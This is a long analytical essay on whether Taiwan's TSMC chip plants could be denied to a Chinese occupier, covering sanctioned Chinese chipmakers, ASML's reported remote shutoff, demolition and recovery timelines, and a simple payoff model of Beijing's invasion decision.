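Fujian Jinhua collapsed fastest. Fujian's provincial government backed the company, which was finishing a plant worth more than $5 billion to make memory chips with technology from UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. The American chipmaker Micron accused both companies of stealing its designs. On 29 October 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying Jinhua without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and UMC suspended its work on the project. Jinhua was still making only trial wafers at the time, and in early 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that it would have to stop altogether that March.

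UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but an American court acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 (Pham and Scholten, *The Chain of Peace*, 2026). By that year Jinhua was selling small quantities of an older type of memory chip. Its collapse shows how badly a new fab needs the toolmakers' engineers during installation. TSMC's fabs already work, and TSMC developed the process itself, so Jinhua is a poor guide to how fast a mature plant would stop, although its chips were far easier to make than TSMC's.

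Yangtze Memory Technologies, or YMTC, is a closer comparison because it was already producing in volume. Its plant in Wuhan makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops. When the US government announced its new rules in October 2022, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA pulled their staff out of the plant. The government added YMTC to its trade blacklist that December. TrendForce warned that the company might have to give up its main product by 2024, and YMTC reportedly laid off about a tenth of its workers.

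YMTC kept developing better chips after the export controls began. Its best chips had 232 layers of memory cells in 2022, and in early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a YMTC drive and found chips with 294. Press estimates put the company's capacity at around 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, up from roughly 100,000 when the controls began. It used the foreign machines it already had and bought Chinese ones where it could, with money from the state.

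YMTC's recovery is the best evidence for McKinney's view that engineers find workarounds. But YMTC had three advantages that a captured TSMC might lack: flash memory does not need EUV lithography, the company kept its own engineers, and many Japanese and European suppliers could still sell to it.

SMIC has come closest to making what TSMC makes. It has never had an EUV machine, because the Dutch government would not license the sale. The United States put SMIC on the blacklist in December 2020, but by mid-2021 the company was shipping a simple 7-nanometre chip for mining cryptocurrency. In August 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, put a much more complex 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a phone. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei processor with a process that SMIC counts as its next generation, though it fits fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC's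 5-nanometre process.

SMIC does this with ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. The light's wavelength is too long to print the finest patterns in one step, so SMIC splits each pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. Each extra printing takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for comparable chips, and that the proportion of its chips that worked was less than a third of TSMC's.

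SMIC has also fallen further behind TSMC. It reached 7 nanometres about three years after TSMC, but took five years to follow it towards 5. Its sales were about $8 billion in 2024, mostly from older types of chip. SMIC also never lost all of its foreign support. ASML could still service many of the older machines under Dutch licences, and Japanese chemicals kept arriving.

Together, these cases suggest that losing the toolmakers' engineers can end a half-finished fab project, but a running fab can adapt over two or three years if its staff stay and some suppliers remain. None of the three companies tried to operate EUV machines without ASML or faced an embargo by every major supplier at once.

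### What China can replace now

China has responded to these sanctions by building up its own toolmakers. NAURA, the largest, makes machines for depositing films, etching and cleaning. AMEC specialises in etching and Piotech in depositing films. When Pottinger surveyed them in 2023, they still bought vacuum systems, power supplies and other subsystems from America, Europe, Japan and South Korea, so even Chinese-made machines could still depend on foreign parts. Pottinger wanted the United States and its allies to restrict those subsystems as well.

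The toolmakers have had time to find other suppliers since then, and the government has given them customers. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. Chinese machines can now handle much of the depositing, etching and cleaning in an older fab, but they are weaker at inspection. In 2025, SMIC was testing a Chinese machine for ordinary lithography. It was meant for 28-nanometre chips, which ASML's machines have been able to pattern for more than a decade.

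EUV is the greatest gap, but China appears to be further along than most outsiders expected. According to a December 2025 Reuters investigation, summarised by TrendForce, a Chinese team finished a prototype EUV machine early that year using parts from older ASML systems, reportedly with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for chips is 2028, though Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. Asia Times, citing the same investigation, adds that the machine is in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen and that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers.

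All of this rests on unnamed sources, and turning a prototype into a useful machine can take many years. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until about 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the design works, but Pham and Scholten wrote in June 2026 that credible assessments put a working Chinese machine no earlier than 2030, and that reliability and the share of good chips remained serious problems.

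China's EUV prototype might matter sooner in an occupied Taiwan than on the mainland. A team that has taken ASML machines apart and rebuilt them has learned something about repairing them. If China captured TSMC's machines with their mirrors intact, that team would have dozens of newer ones to study and strip for parts. It could still fail, because the finest mirrors take Zeiss months to polish and software controls most of what the machine does. But the longer China's own programme continues, the less safe it is to assume that an occupier could never run EUV machines.

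The answer also depends on how advanced the plant is. An occupier with Chinese parts and cooperative local staff could probably restart the older plants, which make chips at 28 nanometres and above, within a year or two. The plants at 7 nanometres and below would probably stop working within months if the foreign embargo held, and any that restarted later would make fewer and worse chips. These are judgements based on the plants' inputs and the three Chinese cases, and no company or government has published a test of them.

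### The network behind TSMC

Phuong Pham, a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, and Melle Scholten, a lecturer at the University of Twente, have built a theory of deterrence on this dependence. They argue that an invasion would be self-defeating because TSMC cannot work without companies that an army in Taiwan cannot reach. In their view, people who speak of a silicon shield have misunderstood what protects Taiwan. If TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, an invader could jump to the front of the industry by seizing the fabs, so the fabs would be a reason to attack. They compare the arrangement to the testudo, the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

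Pham and Scholten argue more broadly that the kind of goods countries trade matters more for peace than the amount. Russia could find other buyers for its oil after it invaded Ukraine, and Japan could capture oil fields in the Second World War and use the oil. Trade in such goods does little to prevent war, since a country can also get them by conquest. They write that a country exporting $10 billion of ordinary steel is more vulnerable than one exporting $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics.

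The evidence is in Scholten and Pham's peer-reviewed article *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). Scholten introduced its key measure, the share of foreign inputs in the goods that countries trade, in a version presented in 2023 under the same title. The article studies international crises using qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each case has certain features and looks for the combinations that go with a particular outcome, here whether the crisis escalated. It concludes that trade built on complex international supply chains generally favours peace, and does so more than ordinary trade, and that bringing production home can unintentionally make conflict more likely. A case study of chips in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington illustrates how this could work.

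The method can show that escalation is rarer where such trade exists, but it is less able to show that the trade is the reason. Countries with elaborate supply chains tend to be rich and stable, and many are allies, so they had other reasons not to fight. The analysis also starts with crises, so it leaves out pairs of countries whose trade prevented a crisis, which could make the effect look smaller than it is. Most important for Taiwan, the supply chain for leading-edge chips is recent and exceptional, so past crises are weak evidence of how China's leaders would weigh it.

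Pham and Scholten also overstate how fragile the supply chain is when they say that it breaks if any supplier drops out. In 2022 and 2026 fabs lost large shares of their neon and helium and kept running. The claim is true of ASML and Zeiss, and perhaps of the Japanese makers of EUV photoresist, but not of suppliers whose product someone else also sells. Hillrichs and Wölfl, in *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, find that nine countries dominate trade in chips and in the materials and equipment for making them. An embargo on most inputs would therefore need several governments to cooperate, but the Dutch and German governments could impose most of an embargo on EUV machines and their parts by themselves.

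This makes the European governments unusually important. Pham and Scholten fear that American tariff threats are driving them towards a chip policy of their own, and note that China's foreign minister courted them in March 2026. The network also depends on China, which controls much of the supply of rare earths, metals that go into magnets and lasers, and has restricted exports of them in its disputes with the United States. A government deciding whether to cut off supplies to an occupied TSMC would have to consider which exports China might restrict in return.

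Pham and Scholten agree with McKinney and Harris that export controls weaken deterrence. They would limit the controls to technology with direct military uses and set conditions for lifting them. They approve of a TSMC fab in Arizona, because it still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, but oppose any attempt to reproduce the whole supply chain in the United States. They admit that their advice assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an invasion by 2030 might reasonably prefer to keep China as far behind as possible now.

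If Pham and Scholten are right about the network, the main argument left for the broken nest proposal is Harris's doubt that foreign countries would keep up a cutoff. Suppliers can return when their governments tire of the losses, but a change of policy would not repair a ruined EUV machine.

### Does conquest pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman examined what occupiers gained from industrial economies in the twentieth century. His cases included the German occupations of Western Europe, the French and Belgian seizure of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's Asian empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that occupiers who were ruthless enough could extract a great deal from modern societies, which many people had believed were too complex and too nationalistic to exploit.

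He attributed this partly to modernity. An industrial society produces far more than its people need to survive, so a conqueror can take more. It already has tax offices, railways and police records that the conqueror can use. Its people rely on wages and ration cards, and most go back to work because they have to eat. Economic historians later estimated that Nazi Germany took more than a third of France's output in each year from 1941 to 1943.

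Stephen Brooks replied that the economies Liberman had studied were disappearing. In a 1999 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and later in his book *Producing Security* (2005), he argued that conquering an advanced country had become much less profitable. Multinational companies have spread production across borders, so a conqueror captures only part of the process. More of an economy's value lies in the knowledge of skilled workers, who may leave and are hard to force to innovate. Foreign companies are also unlikely to invest in an occupied country or share new technology with it. Brooks did not extend the argument to poor countries whose wealth comes from natural resources.

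TSMC fits Brooks's description about as well as any company could. In Liberman's own cases, German officials could keep French factories working because they also controlled much of the coal and steel the factories used. China would control Hsinchu, but not the ASML plant at Veldhoven or the Zeiss works at Oberkochen. Force might get TSMC's engineers to their desks, as it got French workers to theirs. Making them work carefully would be harder, because a guard can count the trucks leaving a factory more easily than he can tell whether an engineer has overlooked a fault on purpose.

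Still, Brooks's argument is about how much a conqueror gains, and a smaller gain may be enough for a patient conqueror. The history of Zeiss, whose mirrors ASML now needs, supports both men. American troops reached the company's home in Jena in 1945 and took away about 80 of its leading scientists and managers before handing the town to the Soviet army. Those scientists and managers founded the West German company that became ASML's supplier. The Soviets shipped most of the machinery in Jena to the Soviet Union, along with several hundred specialists. The remaining workers rebuilt the factory, and for the next four decades it was the Soviet bloc's main maker of precision optics, though it never caught up with the West in lithography.

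## How could the plants be put out of use, and how long would recovery take?

The workers who rebuilt the Zeiss factory in Jena started with a nearly empty building. An occupier of Hsinchu might find anything from running fabs to rubble, depending on what Taiwan, its suppliers and its allies had done. The table lists the main measures from mildest to most destructive. The timings are rough estimates because nobody has tried them on a leading-edge fab.

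| Measure | Who controls it | How fast it works | Is it reversible? | What the occupier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers withdraw service and parts | Toolmakers and their governments | Probably weeks to months for EUV machines, longer for older ones | Yes, if the suppliers return | Working plants that gradually lose capacity |
| Remote disabling | ASML and perhaps TSMC | Probably minutes to hours, if the connection works | Probably, by whoever did it | Intact EUV machines that will not run, and working older machines |
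| Staff leave | The engineers, TSMC and any government that evacuates them | Days to weeks | Yes, if they come back | Complete plants with too few people to run them |
| TSMC shuts the plants down | TSMC | Hours to days | Yes, within days or weeks if suppliers help | Complete plants that it can try to restart |
| Demolition from within | Taiwan's government, with TSMC's help | Hours, after long preparation | Only by replacing the machines, which takes years | Buildings, spare parts and any plants left alone |
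| An ally attacks from outside | The ally's armed forces | Hours to days | Only by replacing the machines, which takes years | Wreckage and whatever the attack missed |

### Withdrawing service and parts

ASML and the other toolmakers could cut off support without touching the plants, by calling their engineers home, stopping shipments of parts and ending remote help. TSMC relies on that help more than an outsider might expect. Mark Liu told CNN that during the pandemic, TSMC's engineers wore augmented-reality glasses to work with engineers in the Netherlands and California.

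There are no good public figures for how soon production would fall. People who spoke to Bloomberg in 2024 said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but the report gave no timeframe. For ASML's older machines in China, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that the share of working chips would start to fall after 12 to 18 months, but cites no source.

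Some older machines may last much longer than that. In September 2024, two Dutch members of parliament asked their government about a press report that Russia was making chips for weapons on old ASML machines. The report claimed that at least 170 spare parts for such machines had entered Russia since the invasion of Ukraine (Van der Burg and Kamminga, 2024, *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga*). If the report is right, those machines were still running after two and a half years of sanctions, partly because smugglers could still get parts.

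Governments would also have a say in whether toolmakers service their machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allied countries to restrict maintenance of advanced chipmaking machines in China, including machines already delivered. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) that companies would need a licence for such work and that officials would normally refuse it. If the allies did not cooperate, Washington could impose the rules directly on their companies. The Dutch government has rejected the bill because it wants to decide on Dutch exports itself, and it also fears that the bill would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. ASML's finance chief has warned that a complete ban on servicing in China would cut its revenue by 14 to 15%.

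### What is known about the remote shutoff

Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, the report that revived McKinney's interest in the threat, appeared on 21 May 2024. It claimed, based on anonymous sources, that TSMC as well as ASML could disable the machines. Two sources said that American officials had privately told Dutch and Taiwanese officials of their concerns about an attack. Two others said that ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion.

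The full report, which TechCentral republished, describes the shutoff only in outline. EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, through which ASML can force a machine to shut down remotely. The sources did not claim that ASML could do the same to its older machines. The report doesn't explain how TSMC itself would shut machines down. It does mention that customers such as TSMC do some routine maintenance and have access to their machines' systems, which may be what the sources meant.

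ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. ASML also declined when The Register, a technology news site, asked about a "kill switch", though it confirmed that its machines need a lot of maintenance. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) noted that ASML's website describes software that "steers and controls" its lithography systems, but said it was uncertain whether the company could turn them off.

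Neither ASML nor the Dutch government appears to have confirmed or denied the shutoff since. ASML came closest in 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised with the company a suspicion that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it and circulated a document in Washington. Bloomberg saw the document, and Jacobs reports its contents in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China. It claimed that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in these machines and that customers could not move them without its help.

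The Dutch government disclosed even less. In July 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the cabinet would not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). The questions he was answering were about the machine supposedly in China, not a shutoff.

ASML's document makes Bloomberg's report more plausible, because a remote shutoff needs some connection to the machine. But a company can monitor a machine without being able to stop it. ASML also had a reason to emphasise how closely it monitors its machines, since it was trying to convince American officials that none had gone missing.

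The public also does not know what an EUV machine does when it loses its connection to ASML. If it is built to stop unless ASML regularly renews its permission, an invader who cut Taiwan's internet cables would also disable the machines. If it keeps running, ASML would have to disable it before the cables were cut, possibly before anyone was sure that an invasion had begun.

Something similar happened on a small scale in Ukraine in 2022. Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the recipients found that it had been locked remotely. They reportedly looked for experts to bypass the lock, and even if that failed, they could still sell the parts.

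China could likewise study and dismantle any EUV machine that the shutoff left intact. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that a single smuggled machine would teach China something about the components and some of the design choices, but not how to make the whole system work reliably or maintain it. In Taiwan, however, China could also capture TSMC technicians who already do some of the routine maintenance.

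### Sending the staff away or switching off the plants

Engineers could leave on their own, but large numbers could get out only if someone organised an evacuation before the airports closed. As early as 2022, American officials reportedly considered evacuating Taiwan's most skilled chip engineers. A few thousand engineers with their families would fill several dozen airliners. It would be hard to choose when to go, because TSMC would lose production if the engineers left at every alarm, but most would probably be unable to leave if they waited for the first missiles.

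TSMC could also switch the plants off. Its 2024 annual report describes drills and recovery plans for earthquakes, droughts and power cuts, but the company is much less open about war and declined to discuss its plans with Fortune (2023). Of the five key TSMC suppliers Fortune looked at, only ASML mentioned "scenario planning" for geopolitical risks in its financial statements.

A shutdown alone would leave an occupier with a complete set of machines in good condition. It would be more effective if TSMC also removed its records of how it makes each chip and kept a copy abroad. TSMC could then restart the plants if the invasion failed, while an occupier would have to rediscover thousands of settings with whatever staff remained. Sending engineers abroad has the same advantage, because they could return if Taiwan stayed free.

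### Demolition and attack

Demolition takes away the occupier's hope of simply turning the machines back on. It also takes away Taiwan's, even if the invasion fails.

Occupiers have sometimes repaired demolished industries faster than the defenders hoped. In late 1916, as German troops advanced through Romania, the British officer John Norton-Griffiths led the destruction of its oil wells and refineries. The Germans got some oil flowing again within about five months, and by 1918 production had recovered to about 80% of its 1914 level. But Germany had its own oil engineers and could make the equipment they needed. China could likewise replace many of a fab's ordinary machines, but no Chinese factory makes EUV machines.

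An ally could attack the plants without Taipei's consent, and the damage would be similar. In 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies would never let the plants fall into Chinese hands. He compared this to Britain's attack on the French fleet in Algeria in July 1940, which was meant to keep the ships from Germany. That attack killed nearly 1,300 French sailors, who had been Britain's allies until a few weeks earlier. An attack on the plants could kill TSMC's staff and people living nearby, and the attacker might not know for some time which machines had survived.

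A war might also badly damage the fabs even if nobody targeted them. Fighting near Hsinchu could cut their power and shake machines that need almost perfectly still floors. So an invader could not count on capturing working plants, even if Taiwan had no plan to disable them.

### How fabs have recovered from accidents

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast, on 3 April 2024. It was the island's strongest in 25 years, but the main fabs are on the other side of the mountains. TSMC's safety systems activated at once. The company had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to the transcript of its *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The company reported no power cuts, no structural damage and no harm to its EUV machines. DIGITIMES Asia had earlier quoted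 an unnamed source who claimed the earthquake had broken beams and columns at the company's 3-nanometre fab in Tainan.

TSMC had to throw away some unfinished wafers. Chen and Lin reported that its loss after insurance was about NT$3 billion ($92 million), less than half a day's sales. Several earthquakes in January 2025 cost TSMC more, which it put at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) after insurance. The largest was weaker than the Hualien earthquake but much closer to the Tainan fabs.

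A computer virus stopped some of TSMC's machines on the evening of 3 August 2018, after staff connected a new machine to the network without checking it properly. By the afternoon of 5 August, the company had about 80% of the affected machines running again and expected to recover the rest the next day (TSMC, 2018). It first estimated the cost at 3% of that quarter's revenue. In its quarterly results, it lowered this to about 2%, or roughly $170 million, and reported that it had made up three-quarters of the affected shipments before the quarter ended (TSMC, 2018).

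The virus is the closest example of software stopping a TSMC fab. TSMC recovered quickly because it controlled the affected computers and had the people to clean them. An occupier would have neither advantage if only ASML could reverse the shutoff.

In January 2019 TSMC discovered that a chemical supplier had delivered a bad batch of photoresist. The fab stayed open throughout, but engineers noticed the problem only when too many finished chips failed their tests, and by then the photoresist had ruined tens of thousands of wafers. TSMC estimated that this would reduce its revenue for the quarter by $550 million, about a week's sales, and planned to replace most of the wafers in the next quarter. The bad batch damaged no machines but cost TSMC far more than the Hualien earthquake. An occupier who had to use untested chemicals would face the same danger with every delivery.

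Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, took longer to recover after losing power in February 2021, when the local utility ordered large customers to stop using electricity during a severe winter storm. Samsung had enough warning to shut down in an orderly way but still needed about six weeks to return to normal production. It reported 71,000 affected wafers and a loss of 300 billion to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million). The Austin fab used older processes than TSMC's newest plants and needed no EUV machines. Its slow recovery suggests a planned shutdown of a whole fab is much harder to reverse than the brief stop after the Hualien earthquake.

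Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars, suffered the worst damage. On 19 March 2021 a fire broke out in its plant at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. It burned about 5% of one floor of the clean room, the sealed space where the machines stand, but smoke and soot spread much further. Renesas had to replace 23 machines. It restarted production after four weeks and reached its previous capacity in late June, about 14 weeks after the fire. The company estimated that a month's stoppage would cost it around 17 billion yen ($156 million) in sales.

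A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to go through the fab, so if a stoppage ruins every wafer inside, customers may wait that long after the restart for new chips.

### Why these recoveries depended on outsiders

In each of these cases, the owner had experienced staff and suppliers who wanted to help. At Naka, as many as 1,600 people a day worked on the recovery, many of them from other companies, and the Japanese government asked toolmakers to send replacement machines quickly. Carmakers were already short of chips, so they had good reason to lend workers. After the 2011 earthquake, reopening the same plant took nearly three months, even with up to 2,500 people a day helping.

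TSMC needed help after the Hualien earthquake too, although it had lost none of its most important machines. Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* (2024) cites industry insiders as saying that lithography machines take longer to recover than most equipment because their suppliers have to help calibrate them. On the earnings call two weeks after the earthquake, C.C. Wei, then TSMC's chief executive, thanked suppliers as well as employees.

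Without that help, faults would accumulate. Suppose that each month 5% of the working EUV machines (an invented figure, for illustration) developed a fault that only ASML could repair. After a year 54% would still work (0.95 to the power of 12), and after two years 29%. ASML normally repairs such faults as they occur, so customers hardly notice them.

Without its suppliers, Renesas could have moved work at the Naka plant to undamaged machines, but it could not have replaced all 23 that it lost. A single missing type of machine can stop a whole line if every wafer has to pass through it. The 14 weeks at Naka therefore indicate how long a well-supported company needs to repair limited damage, but are almost no guide to how long an isolated occupier would need to repair a demolished fab.

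If Taiwan remained free after its fabs were demolished, TSMC could replace them, but recovery would still take years. A new leading-edge fab usually takes two to three years to build and equip. ASML has lately sold 40 to 50 EUV machines a year. TSMC owns more of them than any other company, and if about half of the 314 in use were in Taiwan, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for three to four years. Customers elsewhere would compete for the same machines.

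### What would survive

Engineers who survived the war would still know how to make chips. Those who escaped could join TSMC's existing staff in Arizona and Japan and help expand production there. Those who remained in Taiwan could help the occupier, willingly or not, but their experience would be less useful until someone replaced the demolished machines.

Many of the older fabs would probably survive the milder measures. The shutoff that Bloomberg described applies only to EUV machines, and an occupier could find parts for older equipment more easily, as Russia apparently has. The older fabs would still be valuable to an occupier because they make chips for cars, household appliances and many weapons. Taiwan could deny them to an occupier only by demolishing them too, which would further damage its economy and deprive many factories elsewhere of chips they need.

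None of these measures would affect chips that TSMC had already sold. Processors in data centres anywhere would keep working for years, as long as their owners had electricity and could replace the ones that failed. The world would first lose the supply of new chips, which would hurt companies waiting for deliveries more than those that already had large stocks of AI chips.

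## Would losing the plants change Beijing's decision?

The loss of Taiwan's plants would hurt customers everywhere, but it can prevent an invasion only if China's leaders consider it beforehand and it changes their decision. Roger Cliff, who studies China's armed forces at the US Army War College, discussed this in a March 2022 podcast about the broken nest proposal. He pointed out that McKinney and Harris assume, without saying so, that China decides as one rational person would, by comparing the likely results of invading with the disadvantages of leaving Taiwan as it is.

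### A model of the decision

Suppose that Beijing invades if

p(V + S) − C > −R

Here p is the probability that the invasion succeeds, V is the political value of Taiwan to China's leaders, and S is the value of capturing Taiwan's chip industry. C is the harm China suffers from the war, whether it wins or loses. R is the harm from not invading, for instance because waiting makes peaceful unification less likely. Everything except p is in the same arbitrary units.

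Now suppose Taiwan threatens to disable the plants, and Beijing thinks it would do so with probability q. China can then expect to capture only (1 − q)S. It also expects to lose qD, where D is the harm to China from losing Taiwan's chips. The payoff from invading becomes

p(V + (1 − q)S) − C − qD

The reduction in S is denial of spoils, and D is punishment. D is not multiplied by p because Taiwan would disable the plants once the invasion began, even if the invasion later failed.

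The table uses p = 0.7, V = 80, S = 10, C = 60, R = 5 and D = 8. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Threat | Payoff from invading | Payoff from holding back | Beijing's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (q = 0) | 0.7 × 90 − 60 = 3 | −5 | Invades |
| Even odds (q = 0.5) | 0.7 × 85 − 60 − 4 = −4.5 | −5 | Invades |
| Certain (q = 1) | 0.7 × 80 − 60 − 8 = −12 | −5 | Holds back |
| Certain, but China does not need the chips (q = 1, D = 0) | 0.7 × 80 − 60 = −4 | −5 | Invades |

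If Beijing is certain the threat will be carried out, its payoff from invading falls by 15 points. Seven of those points come from being denied the plants (0.7 × 10) and eight from losing the chips. The payoff has to fall from 3 to below −5 before Beijing prefers to wait, so the threat works only if Beijing thinks it is more than about 53% likely to be carried out (8 ÷ 15). Even if it were certain, losing the plants alone would fall one point short of the eight needed to offset the gain from invading, and losing the chips alone would leave Beijing undecided.

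Better defences could have the same effect. Victory is worth 90 points to Beijing in this example, so each percentage point that Taiwan takes off p lowers Beijing's expected gain from invading by 0.9 points. If p fell below about 61%, Beijing would hold back without any threat to the plants.

### How much would the threat add to the cost of a war?

Eric Chan, a strategist at the headquarters of the US Air Force, wrote a reply to "Broken Nest" for *Parameters* and debated it with McKinney and Harris on a podcast. He argued that a war would harm China so much that D would add little. He said China's leaders had already accounted for most of the economic damage and would worry more about food and fuel than about chips. The fabs at Hsinchu are only about seven miles from a likely landing area, so the fighting would probably wreck them even if Taiwan didn't disable them.

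TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, made the same prediction on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, saying that everything would be destroyed in a war (愛傳媒, *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？*, 2026).

This objection is about what would happen without the threat. If the fighting had an 80% chance of ruining the plants anyway, the payoff from invading would already be −9 (3 − 0.8 × 15), and Beijing would not invade. Making the loss certain would lower the payoff by only three more points. At a 50% chance, the payoff would be −4.5 and Beijing would invade, so making the loss certain would change the decision. Chan accepts that the economic damage is one reason China has not attacked, but he disputes how much more deterrence Taiwan could get from it.

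Harris replied that Taiwan should guarantee the plants would be disabled, rather than rely on the chance that a war would incidentally damage them. He and McKinney made the same point to their Taiwanese critics in Taiwan News. They noted that TSMC's own chairman had described the harm a war would do to the industry as a deterrent, and that their proposal only took this idea further.

Their reply is stronger for the plants in the south than for those in Hsinchu. Hsinchu might well become a battlefield, but TSMC also makes leading-edge chips in Tainan and Kaohsiung. If Taiwan's army collapsed quickly, China might capture some of those plants in good condition. A threat to disable them would therefore add some deterrence even if Chan is right about Hsinchu.

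Chan also argued that the proposal was designed for an earlier generation of Chinese leaders. Xi had accepted serious economic damage when he crushed dissent in Hong Kong, restrained the technology companies, restricted private education and imposed his Covid rules. Unifying the country would finish what Mao could not, and Chan thought the Chinese people would put up with considerable hardship for it. In the model, Chan's argument means V is larger than the proposal assumes. If V were above 90, Beijing would invade even if it were certain to lose the plants.

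McKinney answered that unification is only one of the party's promises, and he did not see how it could keep the economic ones without chips and under sanctions. Chan had said that China already made much of what it used. McKinney replied that China accounted for a third of world chip demand, and that Chinese suppliers met only about 10% of that. Harris cited a *New York Times* report that American intelligence officials believed Xi was worried about access to Taiwanese chips.

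Chan's examples show that Xi will give up growth for political control. But each is a policy he could soften if the damage became too great, as he did in December 2022, when he abandoned most of the Covid restrictions. He could not undo an invasion that way, so he may risk less over Taiwan than his past choices suggest.

McKinney also complained that everyone discussed the chips as if they were the whole plan, when the proposal has four measures. Of the other three, better weapons lower p and raise C, an insurgency makes Taiwan less valuable to hold, and the prospect of Japan and Australia rearming also raises C. Chan thought these were even weaker than the threat to the plants. China's paramilitary police have decades of experience in suppressing unrest, an island is easy to cut off, and the neighbours are rearming anyway.

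Another critique, The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, argued that losing TSMC could hurt Taiwan more than China, partly because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles. It also warned that a threat doesn't become effective just because it would hurt the side making it. This is correct in the model, since Beijing's payoff doesn't include Taiwan's losses. The critique favored a chip embargo, which could impose D without demolishing the plants. But an embargo would leave the plants for China to capture, and it would last only as long as foreign governments kept it up.

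### Would the Americans still come?

Chan believed that Beijing held back mainly because the United States might intervene. This creates a problem for the proposal that is separate from the size of D. If the United States would fight for Taiwan partly to protect its chip supply, it would have less reason to fight once the plants were gone.

Harris acknowledged in the debate that Taiwan's elites treat the industry as a way to bring other countries into the war. He and McKinney wanted to use it to deter an invasion instead. These two uses can conflict. Suppose American help became less likely if the plants were certain to be destroyed, and this raised China's chance of success from 70% to 80%. Beijing's payoff from invading would then be −4 (0.8 × 80 − 60 − 8), and it would invade despite the threat.

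Some Americans already oppose fighting for the plants. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC cannot justify a war with China, a highly motivated nuclear power that would be fighting close to its own coast. He worries that the company's huge investment in American plants could draw Washington into such a war and may come to look like a bribe for American protection.

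The United States has other reasons to defend Taiwan, including its alliances with Japan and the Philippines and Taiwan's position between them. The danger of losing American support is also smaller if Taiwan and its suppliers disable the plants reversibly. Washington could then still hope to recover its chip supply by winning, while China would expect to gain nothing from the plants.

### Estimates of the damage

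Cliff agreed with Chan that the loss of Taiwan's chip industry was unlikely to change China's calculations dramatically. China's exports to the United States and Japan were worth more than $600 billion a year, or nearly 5% of its economy, and both countries would probably stop trading with it in a war. Cliff thought the extra cost of losing the chips would be relatively minor compared with the loss of this trade.

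The confidential study for the American chip industry suggests the opposite. According to Mickle, the consulting firm McKinsey wrote it in 2022 and estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut China's output by 16%, or $2.8 trillion, and America's by 11%, or $2.5 trillion. The American loss would be twice as deep as in the 2008 recession. Many large US technology companies could operate on their stocks of chips for several months before their businesses broke down.

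If those figures are right, the loss of chips alone would cost China more than three times the share of its economy that Cliff attributed to exports to the United States and Japan. The study assumes that Taiwan's factories stop supplying any chips, including the ordinary ones in cars and appliances. A missing chip worth a few dollars can hold up a finished car, so the damage is far larger than the value of the chips.

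The study warrants caution. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned it with encouragement from the Biden administration, which was trying to persuade the industry to take the danger seriously. Outsiders can't check its calculations. China has also built many plants for older chips since 2022, so losing Taiwan's plants would probably hurt it less today.

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics, a research service, estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. The estimate assumes a local conflict that draws in the United States, and it includes the loss of chips, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and falls in financial markets. China's output would fall by about 17% and America's by about 7%. In a blockade without a war, China's would fall by about 9% and America's by about 3%.

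The two studies are hard to reconcile. McKinsey estimates that losing the chips alone would cost China almost as much as Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cost it in total. Unless the rest of a war would add very little, which is implausible, either McKinsey's estimate is too high or Bloomberg's 17% is too low. If Bloomberg is right, the chips account for only part of that 17%, and Chan's view looks more reasonable.

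Neither study estimates D as the model uses it. D includes only harm to China, so it leaves out most of the $10 trillion. It also excludes any harm that an allied embargo would cause anyway, so D could be anywhere from almost none of the 16% to nearly all of it.

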